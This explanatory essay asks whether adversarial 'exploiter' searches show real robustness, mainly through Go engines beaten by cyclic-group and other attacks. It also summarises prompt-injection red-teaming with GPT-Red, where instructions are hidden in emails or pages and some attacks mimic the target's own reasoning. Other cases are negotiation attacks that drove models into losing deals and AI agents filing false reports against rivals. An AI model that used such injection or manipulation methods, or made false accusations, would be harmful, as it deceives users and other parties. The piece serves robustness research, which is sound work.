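# Do exploiter searches reveal what stronger agents could do, or only what the search can find?

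## What does an exploiter search measure?

Exploiter search tests an artificial agent, or a set of rules, by setting another agent to beat it. Designers train or prompt this second agent, the exploiter, to find behaviour that defeats or games one particular opponent, the target. Researchers have run such searches against programs that play Go and poker, against language models and against auctions. Go researchers call the two sides adversaries and victims, while language-model researchers call them attackers and defenders, or call the practice red-teaming.

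Designers usually train exploiters, patch the target against whatever the exploiters find, and repeat. After some rounds the exploiters mostly fail, and the designer must decide whether the target is safe from stronger agents. This is hard to judge because an exploiter can fail for reasons unrelated to the target.

OpenAI trained an exploiter for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and a language model that reads the text obeys them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this exploiter, also called GPT-Red, which OpenAI then used to harden its model GPT-5.6. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded in scenarios that neither had trained on, a lower rate than for any earlier model in the comparison. Wallace and colleagues still write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they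 acknowledge in a footnote that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. The 4% figure measures one exploiter's success against one target, and it may not hold for a different or later exploiter.

### The target and its worst case

The target of an exploiter search can be a mechanism as well as an agent. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes and payments. The standard example is an auction, where the rules use the bids to determine who gets which item and who pays what. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies a reporting scheme in which AI agents competing for attention or customers could report rivals for breaking the rules, and any report removed the accused agent. Some agents, which had earlier been trained on bad medical advice and insecure code unrelated to the task, filed false reports against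 competitors. In two of three simulated environments, the scheme removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as badly behaved ones. Ye and Steinhardt then redesigned the scheme around a running estimate of each agent's reliability, with penalties that grow for repeated false reports. Their best version halved the rate of wrongful removals while catching as many real offenders.

The strongest possible exploiter plays a best response, the strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed target. The target's exploitability is what a best response gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play. For a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the definition is exact. Write u(π, σ) for the target's average payoff when the target plays strategy π and the exploiter plays σ, and V for the target's average payoff when both sides play perfectly. Then:

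exploitability of π = V − min over σ of u(π, σ)

The minimum is taken over every strategy available to the exploiter, and the σ that reaches it is the best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages this quantity over the two player positions. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) sums it instead, and extends the idea to any number of players by measuring how much each could gain by changing strategy alone. Figures from different papers therefore need converting before anyone compares them.

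In rock-paper-scissors, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, V = 0. Suppose the target plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An exploiter that always plays paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.25 a game, so paper is the best response and the target's exploitability is 0.25.

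### Why a failed search proves nothing by itself

Now suppose that the search never tries paper. The best it can do is break even with rock, so it reports a gain of zero and the target looks perfect, though the target hasn't changed. In general, a trained exploiter plays one of the strategies over which the minimum is taken, so its true average gain can't exceed the exploitability. Every exploiter search therefore yields a lower bound on exploitability.

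In principle, one could close the gap by computing the best response exactly. Fixing the target's strategy turns the exploiter's task into a single-agent problem, as Timbers and colleagues point out, and standard reinforcement learning can then look for a solution. But in a large game, learning cannot certify that it has found the best one. An exact calculation has to work through the whole game tree, which is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^14 decision points, and infeasible for the no-limit version, with about 10^160. Software testing has a similar limit. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that tests can reveal bugs but never prove that none remain. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, because one can try them all. Checking every possibility is likewise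 feasible in a small game, but not in Go.

Researchers who train exploiters usually acknowledge that a stronger exploiter might do better than theirs. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, warns that an optimal exploiter might outperform its neural network. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) gives the same warning for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters by different methods and keeps the best score, but still calls the result a lower bound. Taking the best of three can tighten that bound, but it doesn't show how much better an optimal exploiter could do.

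An exploiter can fail even when its target has weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues ran an exploiter against successive versions of a chess agent. It beat a version from early in the agent's training but made no progress against later ones. Those later versions were not perfect, since even at full strength the agent could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5 of its settings. The researchers attribute the failure to the exploiter, which started from a random network and never won a first game, so it had no success to learn from. A successful search is easier to interpret, because one reliable exploit establishes that the weakness exists.

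To patch a target, a designer needs to know which weaknesses it has and how hard each is to find. Even an exact figure for exploitability would not provide this information. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess player who loses to one ingenious line of play has the same exploitability as a player who always resigns. It helps to sort exploits into exploit classes, groups that rest on the same underlying weakness however much they differ in detail.

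### What goes into a result

Whether an exploiter search succeeds depends on the target's weaknesses, the search method and the exploiter's capability. Published success rates do not separate these three factors.

The weaknesses come largely from the target's own training. Many game programs learn by self-play, in games against copies of themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters that beat the Go engine KataGo but lost to amateurs. They expect self-play to have already removed the easily found exploits. The remaining exploits will tend to be in situations that copies of the program seldom reach when playing each other. Adversarial training addresses these directly by training the target on exploits found against it.

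In co-training, the target and exploiters train together or in turns, each adapting to the other. GPT-Red was co-trained with a defending model. In each round, it practised on the defender and then submitted a final attack. GPT-Red received a reward if the attack succeeded, and the defender received one for resisting it and finishing its original task. Both models then updated. If the attacker's success rate falls, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have forgotten attacks that used to work. To check, Wallace and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training. They found that later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, old and new.

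The search method affects the result even when the target and the underlying attacker stay the same. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over 100 units, with a private cost of 30 on each side, which left a surplus of 40 to share. An attacker with its initial prompt took about 20 from every target, an even split. The researchers then rewrote the prompt repeatedly, keeping the versions that earned the most. The resulting attacker took 39 from GPT-5.2 and 65 from GPT-OSS-120B. Since 65 is more than the surplus of 40, GPT-OSS-120B was accepting deals at a loss of 25 units.

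The

 search method also affects which weaknesses are found. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned exploiter with local best response, an older technique that looks a short way ahead and assumes that the opponent will simply call. Against a target that always calls, local best response found 99% of the true exploitability and the learned exploiter found 69%. Against a target that plays at random, local best response found 65% and the learned exploiter 99%.

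Capability means how well an agent performs across tasks or against ordinary opponents. An agent can be highly capable without being good at exploiting a particular target. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-perfect player of Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, against a very exploitable one. The near-perfect player won only 30% of what a best response would have won, because perfect play protects against every opponent rather than exploiting the faults of a particular one.

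For language models, capability and method are harder to separate. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and the general model GPT-5.5 made similar progress at first, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept making progress. GPT-Red is GPT-5.5 with much more training, most of it in attacking, so the gap may come more from specialised practice than from general ability.

### The capability reading and the search reading

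On the capability reading, exploiter results mainly reflect how capable the exploiter is. Exploits differ in difficulty, and an exploiter finds most of the ones it is capable of finding. Adding exploiters of the same capability should therefore turn up the few that remain and then little else, while more capable exploiters should find harder exploits. A designer could then plot success against capability and extrapolate to agents that nobody has built yet. If a strong exploiter failed, that would be evidence about how a slightly stronger one would do. GPT-Red's training offers some support for this reading. Crude attempts to override the system's instructions appeared early, and more intricate attacks, such as planted text that mimics the target's own reasoning, appeared only later.

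The search reading attributes the results mainly to the search distribution, which is how likely a method is to find each class of exploit, given its starting point, reward and budget. If this is right, more exploiters of the same kind should mostly repeat earlier finds. More capable exploiters might also repeat them, only faster, while a different method could immediately find an exploit that a hundred earlier runs had missed. GPT-Red's history also supports this reading. In preliminary runs against a single defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, and Wallace and colleagues had to add many different defenders to prevent this. Martin and Sandholm saw an extreme form of this narrowing in some of their games. They kept several candidate best responses but trained only the current leader, so when one candidate dominated, the others never improved.

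*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) formalizes the worry that an exploiter search measures only what it can find. Let R(c) be the target's rate of survival against the best attacks of class c. The target's robustness is the smallest R(c) over all classes. A test that covers only some classes measures the smallest R(c) among those, so it overstates robustness unless it includes the class with the lowest R(c) overall. The paper's experiment shows that a search can have a higher success rate while covering fewer attack techniques. With 529 attempts per scenario against the same model, a search that kept refining one strong opening attack broke 67% of scenarios using 20 of 34 known techniques. A search that swept through a catalogue of techniques broke 43% using 31.

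### A simple model of discovery

A toy model makes the disagreement more precise. It is an illustration and not a fit to any data. Suppose that one run of a search finds exploit class i with probability pᵢ. The run misses the class with probability 1 − pᵢ, and N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N

| Chance of a find in one run | After 10 runs | After 100 runs |
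|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Adding exploiters of the same kind raises N, while changing their capability or the search method changes pᵢ. Raising pᵢ from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the chance of finding that class in ten runs from about 10% to 40%. With pᵢ still at 0.01, reaching 40% would take about 51 runs. If pᵢ is zero, the class can't be found however many runs are added, unless pᵢ changes. On the capability reading, pᵢ rises with capability for most classes, including those now at or near zero. On the search reading, pᵢ depends mostly on the method, and many of the zeros will stay at zero however capable the exploiter becomes.

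If a search has a 0.01 chance per run of finding one class of exploits and no chance of finding another, ten runs will usually find neither, so the results won't distinguish the two. Statistical estimates of undiscovered classes can help with the first class but not the second.

The formula has some empirical backing. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for repeated attempts by language models and tests it on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get models to fulfil. For each item, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all items often improved much more slowly, because a few items with tiny chances of success made up most of what stayed unsolved. These items are single problems and requests rather than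 exploit classes, so the parallel is loose. It does suggest that more runs of an unchanged search should bring steady but slowing progress, and that the slowdown is not evidence that the target has few exploits left.

Auctions offer a rough counterpart to the difference between N and pᵢ. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies regret, the most a bidder can gain by misstating what the items are worth to them while the other bids stay fixed. The usual search starts from many random false bids and improves each in small steps. For one learned auction with three bidders and ten items, increasing the starts from 300 to 1,000, with 100 steps each, raised the estimated regret from 0.00014 to 0.00017. Increasing the steps from 100 to 2,000, with 300 starts, raised it from 0.00014 to 0.00467, a 33-fold rise. The comparison somewhat favors steps,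 since their number grew twentyfold and the number of starts little more than threefold, but adding starts still did very little when each search stopped too early.

Real searches also break the model's assumptions. Exploiters that share their discoveries are not independent. A patch can change the probabilities for classes it wasn't meant to affect, so a designer who patches after every find samples from a slightly different target each time.

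## How did programs that lose to amateurs beat a superhuman Go engine?

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo twice with the same method, and both of the resulting exploiters were bad at Go. The first won with a trick that a simple rule could block. The researchers added the rule and searched again, and the second exploiter found a much deeper weakness.

The approach came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained exploiters against humanoid players that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the exploiter won 86% after less than 3% as much training as its target. It never stood up, and lay on the ground in contorted positions while the runner stumbled. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the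 exploiter had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough. These runners were clumsy, though, and unlike KataGo, they could not look ahead.

### Go, tree search and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses, and a group with two separate eyes is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins, after a small bonus for white.

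KataGo's neural network looks at a position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo can play straight from the policy, which is called playing without search. Usually it also builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and each position it adds counts as one visit. To decide where to look next, it follows the move m with the highest score:

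score(m) = Q(m) + α · P(m) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(m))

Q(m) is the average value of the positions explored so far after m, and P(m) is the policy's probability for m. N counts the visits to the current position and everything below it, n(m) counts those that went through m, and α is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good so far, and the second is larger for plausible moves that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the moves that are worst for KataGo.

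More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search and becomes superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

### How the exploiter trains

The exploiter played all its training games against a frozen KataGo, whereas in self-play both sides learn. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

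The exploiter also searched differently. An ordinary search uses the player's own network to choose the opponent's replies, which makes little sense when the opponent plays very differently. So whenever an imagined line reached KataGo's turn, the exploiter's search drew a move from the policy given by KataGo's network. On its own turns it used essentially the formula above. This method requires running KataGo's network on any position, but not seeing its weights. But the simulated KataGo never searches, even when the real one does. A variant runs a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the exploiter's compute by KataGo's number of visits.

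The exploiter's network started from random weights because Wang and colleagues wanted it to explore for weaknesses instead of becoming a slightly stronger KataGo. A random player loses almost every game against a strong engine, so the exploiter trained on a curriculum, a series of gradually harder opponents. These included checkpoints, the saved versions that KataGo's developers have released from throughout its training. In the longer of the two runs, the exploiter first played a small early checkpoint and moved on to the next each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the final version, that opponent started at 2 visits per move and doubled at each step up to 131,072, and the exploiter had to win 75% of games before each increase. The exploiter's own network remained much smaller than KataGo's, using about a forty-eighth of the computation to evaluate a position.

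### The passing trick

The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the exploiter took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a data-center graphics chip, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The exploiter secures one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board. It then places a few stones in KataGo's area and passes. KataGo's network predicts a huge win, so KataGo passes too, which ends the game. Human players would agree that the stray stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games remove only stones that are provably dead, and an empty region counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The stray stones therefore cancel most of KataGo's territory. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points after its last move before passing, then lost by about 86.

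*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players considered this a quirk of computer scoring and not a real exploit. The objection is fair as a comment on KataGo's understanding of Go as humans play it. But KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on, which the experimenters had also set it to play by, with its optional features for human-style play turned off.

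The trick was also easy to find. Against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, a program won every game by playing random legal moves until it could win by passing. A little search was enough to stop the exploiter most of the time. When KataGo used just 8 visits per move, the exploiter's win rate fell to 15%. The exploiter won 88% of games when it used the more compute-intensive search, which simulated those 8 visits, but only 8% when KataGo used 16 visits. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched engine, which otherwise played about as well as before.

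### The cyclic attack

In the comments on the LessWrong forum's version of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a member of the team recalls that they doubted the second search could beat the patched engine and considered cancelling it. They let it run because they had idle chips, and a few days later the win rate jumped. If they had needed the chips, they might have concluded that one small patch had made KataGo robust against this method.

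The finished exploiter used 600 visits per move. It won all 1,048 of its games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It also won 97.3% against the original engine at 4,096 visits, so the patch did not cause the losses. Against the original, it still won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though each of these last two figures comes from only 50 games.

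The attack targets a cyclic group, a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. The exploiter first builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo forms the ring by surrounding it. Over the next hundred moves or so, the exploiter surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could usually save its stones with a simple move that a beginner might find, but it plays elsewhere because its network still estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. The exploiter then fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures it.

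The exploiter wins or loses by a wide margin. In the sample games at ten million visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. If the ring survives, the exploiter has given up most of the board and gained nothing in return.

In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, says he suspects that the network counts liberties by something like walking along a group in every direction until it reaches the ends. A ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly and judge the group to be very safe. He estimates that this shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural games, which leaves self-play little pressure to correct it. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed the color of one or two stones, which broke the ring but left the game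 otherwise almost unchanged. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically, which shows that the ring matters but not that the network is double-counting. In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

Wu had also noticed the weakness before. He writes in the thread that he had tested other engines a couple of years earlier and found that they, too, had great trouble with cyclic groups. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained the exploiter. The exploiter added a reliable way to steer a game into positions with cyclic groups, which almost never arise on their own.

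### How little Go the exploiters knew

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat both exploiters. *Human games*, a collection of the project's game records, lists his wins over the passing exploiter by more than 250 points and over the cyclic exploiter by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The cyclic exploiter also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. These tests slightly handicapped it because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when its opponents were human.

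The results are therefore non-transitive. The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats any amateur, and an amateur beats the exploiter. A ranking by general strength would put the exploiter last and predict that it never beats KataGo.

Looking further ahead didn't help the exploiter either. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and more may have hurt. A more accurate model of KataGo did help. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the exploiter had a winning advantage over KataGo at a million visits and then lost it. When the exploiter's search, still using 600 visits of its own, simulated KataGo as a player that also searches, it found the right move in all five. Two positions needed only 10 simulated visits per reply, and the hardest needed 100,000.

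### Which targets the exploits worked on

Exploits that beat a strong version of KataGo often failed against a weaker one, so they don't simply range from easy to hard. The cyclic exploiter's final strategy worked well against a mid-training checkpoint but poorly against the earliest one in its curriculum. The strategy it had first learned against that earliest checkpoint did not work well against later ones. The passing exploiter became so specialized in beating the final KataGo that its win rate against the mid-training checkpoint fell to about 22%.

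A Go expert on the team looked at sample games to see why the earliest checkpoint held up against an intermediate version of the attack. The checkpoint played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. It did not seem to understand the danger any better. An exploit can therefore fail against a weaker player by accident, even if that player doesn't understand the threat.

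Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic exploiter, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Top human players almost never beat these engines, so even these rates point to a real weakness, though they badly understate it. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that the engines misjudge the same final positions but choose different moves on the way there. The exploiter had memorized KataGo's usual moves, and it left itself vulnerable to replies that KataGo would not play but another engine might happen to.

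Kellin Pelrine's games support this view. Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, studied the exploiter's games and then played the attack without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the Go server. He even beat that bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a top human would beat anyone. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, while the exploiter won 6% against a Leela Zero that could use up to 40,000. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Pelrine had learned the idea of the attack, and he knew enough Go to adapt it when an opponent played differently.

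All these engines use convolutional networks, which pass information between neighboring points on the board layer by layer. That could explain why they share the flaw, but another part of the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that an engine using a vision transformer instead was also vulnerable. KataGo's developers later added cyclic positions to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested several other defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

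### Capability or search?

Some evidence here supports the capability reading. The attack got harder as the target improved, and the exploiter had to get better at it. About 220 million steps into training, it was winning by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. That worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps it mostly used rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million, when it began to set its traps further in advance. In a sample of games from an older version of the exploiter, which had trained only against targets with up to 256 visits, KataGo's fatal mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. The average was 8.4 moves in games that the finished exploiter won against KataGo at ten million visits.

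The cyclic exploiter was also a somewhat better Go player than the passing exploiter, judging by its smaller losses to the novice. It might have won more games with more skill. The team's expert examined ten of its losses. In four of them, the exploiter could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn with correct play, but let the ring escape, likely because it played Go poorly and had a poor model of KataGo.

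The cyclic exploiter took 14% of KataGo's training compute, about a hundred times as much as the passing exploiter, but this is weaker evidence of a more capable agent than it seems. The exploiter played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. Its compute went mainly to generating games, and each game took more compute as the target used more visits, so much of the 14% went to running KataGo. An earlier version of the exploiter, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

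The search reading better explains which weaknesses turned up. In another run against the patched KataGo, Wang and colleagues started the exploiter from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. It found neither of the other two exploits, but learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. A sensible player would pass, but the patch had made passing illegal, so KataGo had to play the losing move. This exploit failed against the unpatched engine because the patch had created the weakness. With the same method and patched target as in the cyclic run, a different starting point led to a different exploit class. There were too few runs to tell how often each start would lead to each class.

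KataGo's own training is the strongest evidence against the view that exploiter searches reveal what stronger agents could do. KataGo played about 57 million games against itself, with far more skill than the exploiter, and did not learn to exploit cyclic groups. The exploiter learned to do it in about a million games. Both were trained to win at Go, but KataGo's opponent in self-play was a copy that also rated cyclic groups as safe, so its search would rarely try the moves that capture them.

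## Why did later Go exploiters keep finding the same kind of weakness?

KataGo's developers and Tseng and colleagues tried three defenses against the cyclic attack, and new exploiters beat all of them. Nearly all of these exploiters won as the original had, by capturing a ring of stones. If exploiters reveal only what the search can find, we would expect repeating the same method to give similar results. But most of the new exploiters began as copies of one that already used the cyclic attack, so they were hardly independent searches. The two that didn't begin as copies of it are more informative.

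### Training on hand-made positions

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its self-play games from positions that already contain a ring. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found new cases. KataGo's creator, David Wu, reported that within two months the network judged many such positions very differently. After several hundred million training steps, the original exploiter's win rate fell sharply.

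The defense failed against exploiters that could adapt to it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original exploiter by continuing its training against a new target, a KataGo network from May 2023. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that exploiter against a series of later networks. It won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The stones inside its rings formed nearly the same shape every time, while those in the original attack varied more. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked.

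In February 2024, Wu added positions from this exploiter to KataGo's training, and the exploiter's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an earlier exploiter, from May 2023, against the May 2024 network. The new version built bigger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training because of the cost.

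The new attack also showed that the December 2023 network was more vulnerable than the previous attack had suggested. The new attack, which uses oblong rings, won 35% of games against that network at 65,536 visits. The exploiter that had trained against the network won only 27%, after nearly four times as much fine-tuning. Tseng and colleagues guess that this exploiter had happened to find a narrow form of the attack that small changes could not improve.

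### Nine rounds of attack and defense

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original exploiter. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current exploiter, then fine-tuned the exploiter against the improved KataGo. During its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the exploiter and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary play. Finding attacks took far more compute than defending against them. Over nine rounds, training KataGo took the equivalent of 282 days on one V100 chip, and training the exploiter took 5,114.

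Each of Tseng and colleagues' targets soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the exploiter it was training on. It also kept beating the earlier exploiters, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. A commenter in Wu's thread had imagined a network that learns to guard against rings in one corner but loses to them in the next, then forgets the first corner while learning about the second. An exploiter could keep beating such a network indefinitely by moving from corner to corner.

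The exploiters therefore had to find something new, and each time they found a different ring. The second-round exploiter built a very large group inside the ring. In rounds four to six, the exploiters marked out their own territory and let KataGo invade, and the invading stones closed the ring. The ninth-round exploiter kept its inner group small and diamond-shaped. It won 59% of games against the final target when the target used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536. The 2022 KataGo network won 66% against the same target when both used 4,096 visits, so the exploiter did almost as well with 600 visits and a much smaller network.

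In some rounds the defense looked stronger than it was. The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once their targets used 16 or more visits, but the ninth exploiter beat those same targets even at 4,096 visits, so they had been open to a cyclic attack all along. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker exploiters were stuck in local minima, where they kept refining an attack that somewhat worked and small changes could not lead them to a better one. Shorter training may also have contributed in rounds six and eight, which used about 300 chip-days each compared with about 1,000 for round nine, but it can't fully explain round five, which used 862.

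The exploiter's progress also depended on its training schedule. In round four, it won only 3% of games when its target jumped to 64 visits, and 5% after more practice against an easier version. It made better progress once the researchers started the target at 4 visits and raised the number gradually.

### When an exploiter stops improving

The nine exploiters descended from one another, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more that had never played the intermediate targets. One of these, which started from the original cyclic exploiter, passes on its first few moves and then sets up a ring. It won 91% of games against the final target at 512 visits.

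They trained the other exploiter from an earlier checkpoint of the original, which could beat KataGo at one visit per move but did not yet use rings to do it. This exploiter also learned a cyclic attack, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. The researchers call it the atari exploiter, after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move.

The atari exploiter gets KataGo to build a ring that includes several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap between them, and it is normally a safe connection because a player who loses one point in the gap can take the other. The exploiter surrounds the ring and threatens to cut one of the joints. When KataGo connects the joint, it fills the ring's last liberty, and the exploiter captures the whole ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the many stones the exploiter had left in atari.

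Both attacks mostly fail when the target has much more lookahead. At 4,096 visits, the atari exploiter won 4% of games and the other won 5%, and further training brought little improvement. But the ninth-round exploiter won 59% against the same target at the same visit count, so the two plateaus alone would have wrongly suggested that the target was close to safe at high visit counts.

A plateau may not be permanent. The original exploiter had stalled before its sudden breakthrough, and Tseng and colleagues could not tell whether the atari exploiter had reached its limit or was about to improve just as suddenly.

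More training might have helped. Six of the exploiters trained against hardened versions of KataGo that used roughly 1,000 visits or fewer, and three of them learned attacks that kept working at much higher visit counts. Those three used the most compute, including the compute spent on the networks they started from. But they also started from exploiters that had already trained against a hardened KataGo, while the other three started from ones that had trained only against the undefended engine. Six runs are too few to tell whether the amount of training or the starting point made the difference.

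### A different kind of network

The third defense tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. Convolutional layers might have contributed to the faulty way of counting liberties that Wu suspects in KataGo. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each of its layers can relate any patch to any other, so it might avoid the mistake.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer engine from scratch by self-play. They estimate that the engine plays just below the best human level at 32,768 visits and above that level at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. Without further training, the original exploiter still won 2.5% of games against the engine at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits.

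The engine also made a familiar kind of error. On an 11-by-11 board, it gave White an 80% chance of winning from a ring position that Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%. Because the board is small, it is less likely that the network merely had too few layers to take in the whole ring, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error. As the engine trained, it became stronger at ordinary Go but also more vulnerable to the original exploiter.

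The table lists the main attacks. Compute is the total used to produce each exploiter, including the network it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its target.

| Target | Exploiter started from | Win rate (target's visits) | Compute | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic exploiter | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% | Ring, same inner shape |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic exploiter | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% | Large oblong ring |
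| Ninth-round KataGo | Eighth-round exploiter | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% | Ring, small inner group |
| Ninth-round KataGo | Cyclic exploiter | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 9% | Ring after opening passes |
| Ninth-round KataGo | Early checkpoint | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% | Ring with bamboo joints |
| Transformer engine | Cyclic exploiter | 78% (65,536) | 467% | Ring on a crowded board |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint | 91% (512) | 6% | Gift of two stones |

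The transformer's 467% is high mostly because the engine had so little training. The fine-tuning alone used about 73% as much compute as training the engine. On the same accounting, the original exploiter used 10% of KataGo's training compute, rather than the 14% that Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute.

### The gift attack

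Only two exploiters in the table started without a ring attack, and one of them found a different kind of weakness. Its exploit depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a move that lets the exploiter capture two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to take one stone back, but the rule forbids it because that would repeat an earlier position, so a dead group of the exploiter's stones becomes alive again.

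This mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives the moves that superko forbids as input, as Tseng and colleagues note. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong summary of the research, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when he changes the superko rule. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralized from those games.

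The gift attack takes only two or three moves to play out, so a deeper search can detect it, and the exploiter's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. With a ring, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended engines by hand, found the same difference. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. With the large oblong ring, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. Most of the training schedules kept increasing the target's visits as the exploiter improved, which would favor attacks that still work against deeper search. This may be one reason exploiters kept finding rings.

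The gift weakness was probably in KataGo well before anyone found it. When Wu examined older networks, he found that they misjudged the same positions. The exploiter won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits, apparently because it had learned to steer only the December 2023 network into them. If so, earlier searches had missed an existing weakness.

### Starting point, target and chance

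The repeated cyclic attacks show that none of the defenses removed the weakness, but not how often a new search would find it. A search that starts from a cyclic exploiter already has the basic strategy and only needs to adjust the ring, so the nine iterated exploiters count as one line of search rather than nine separate discoveries.

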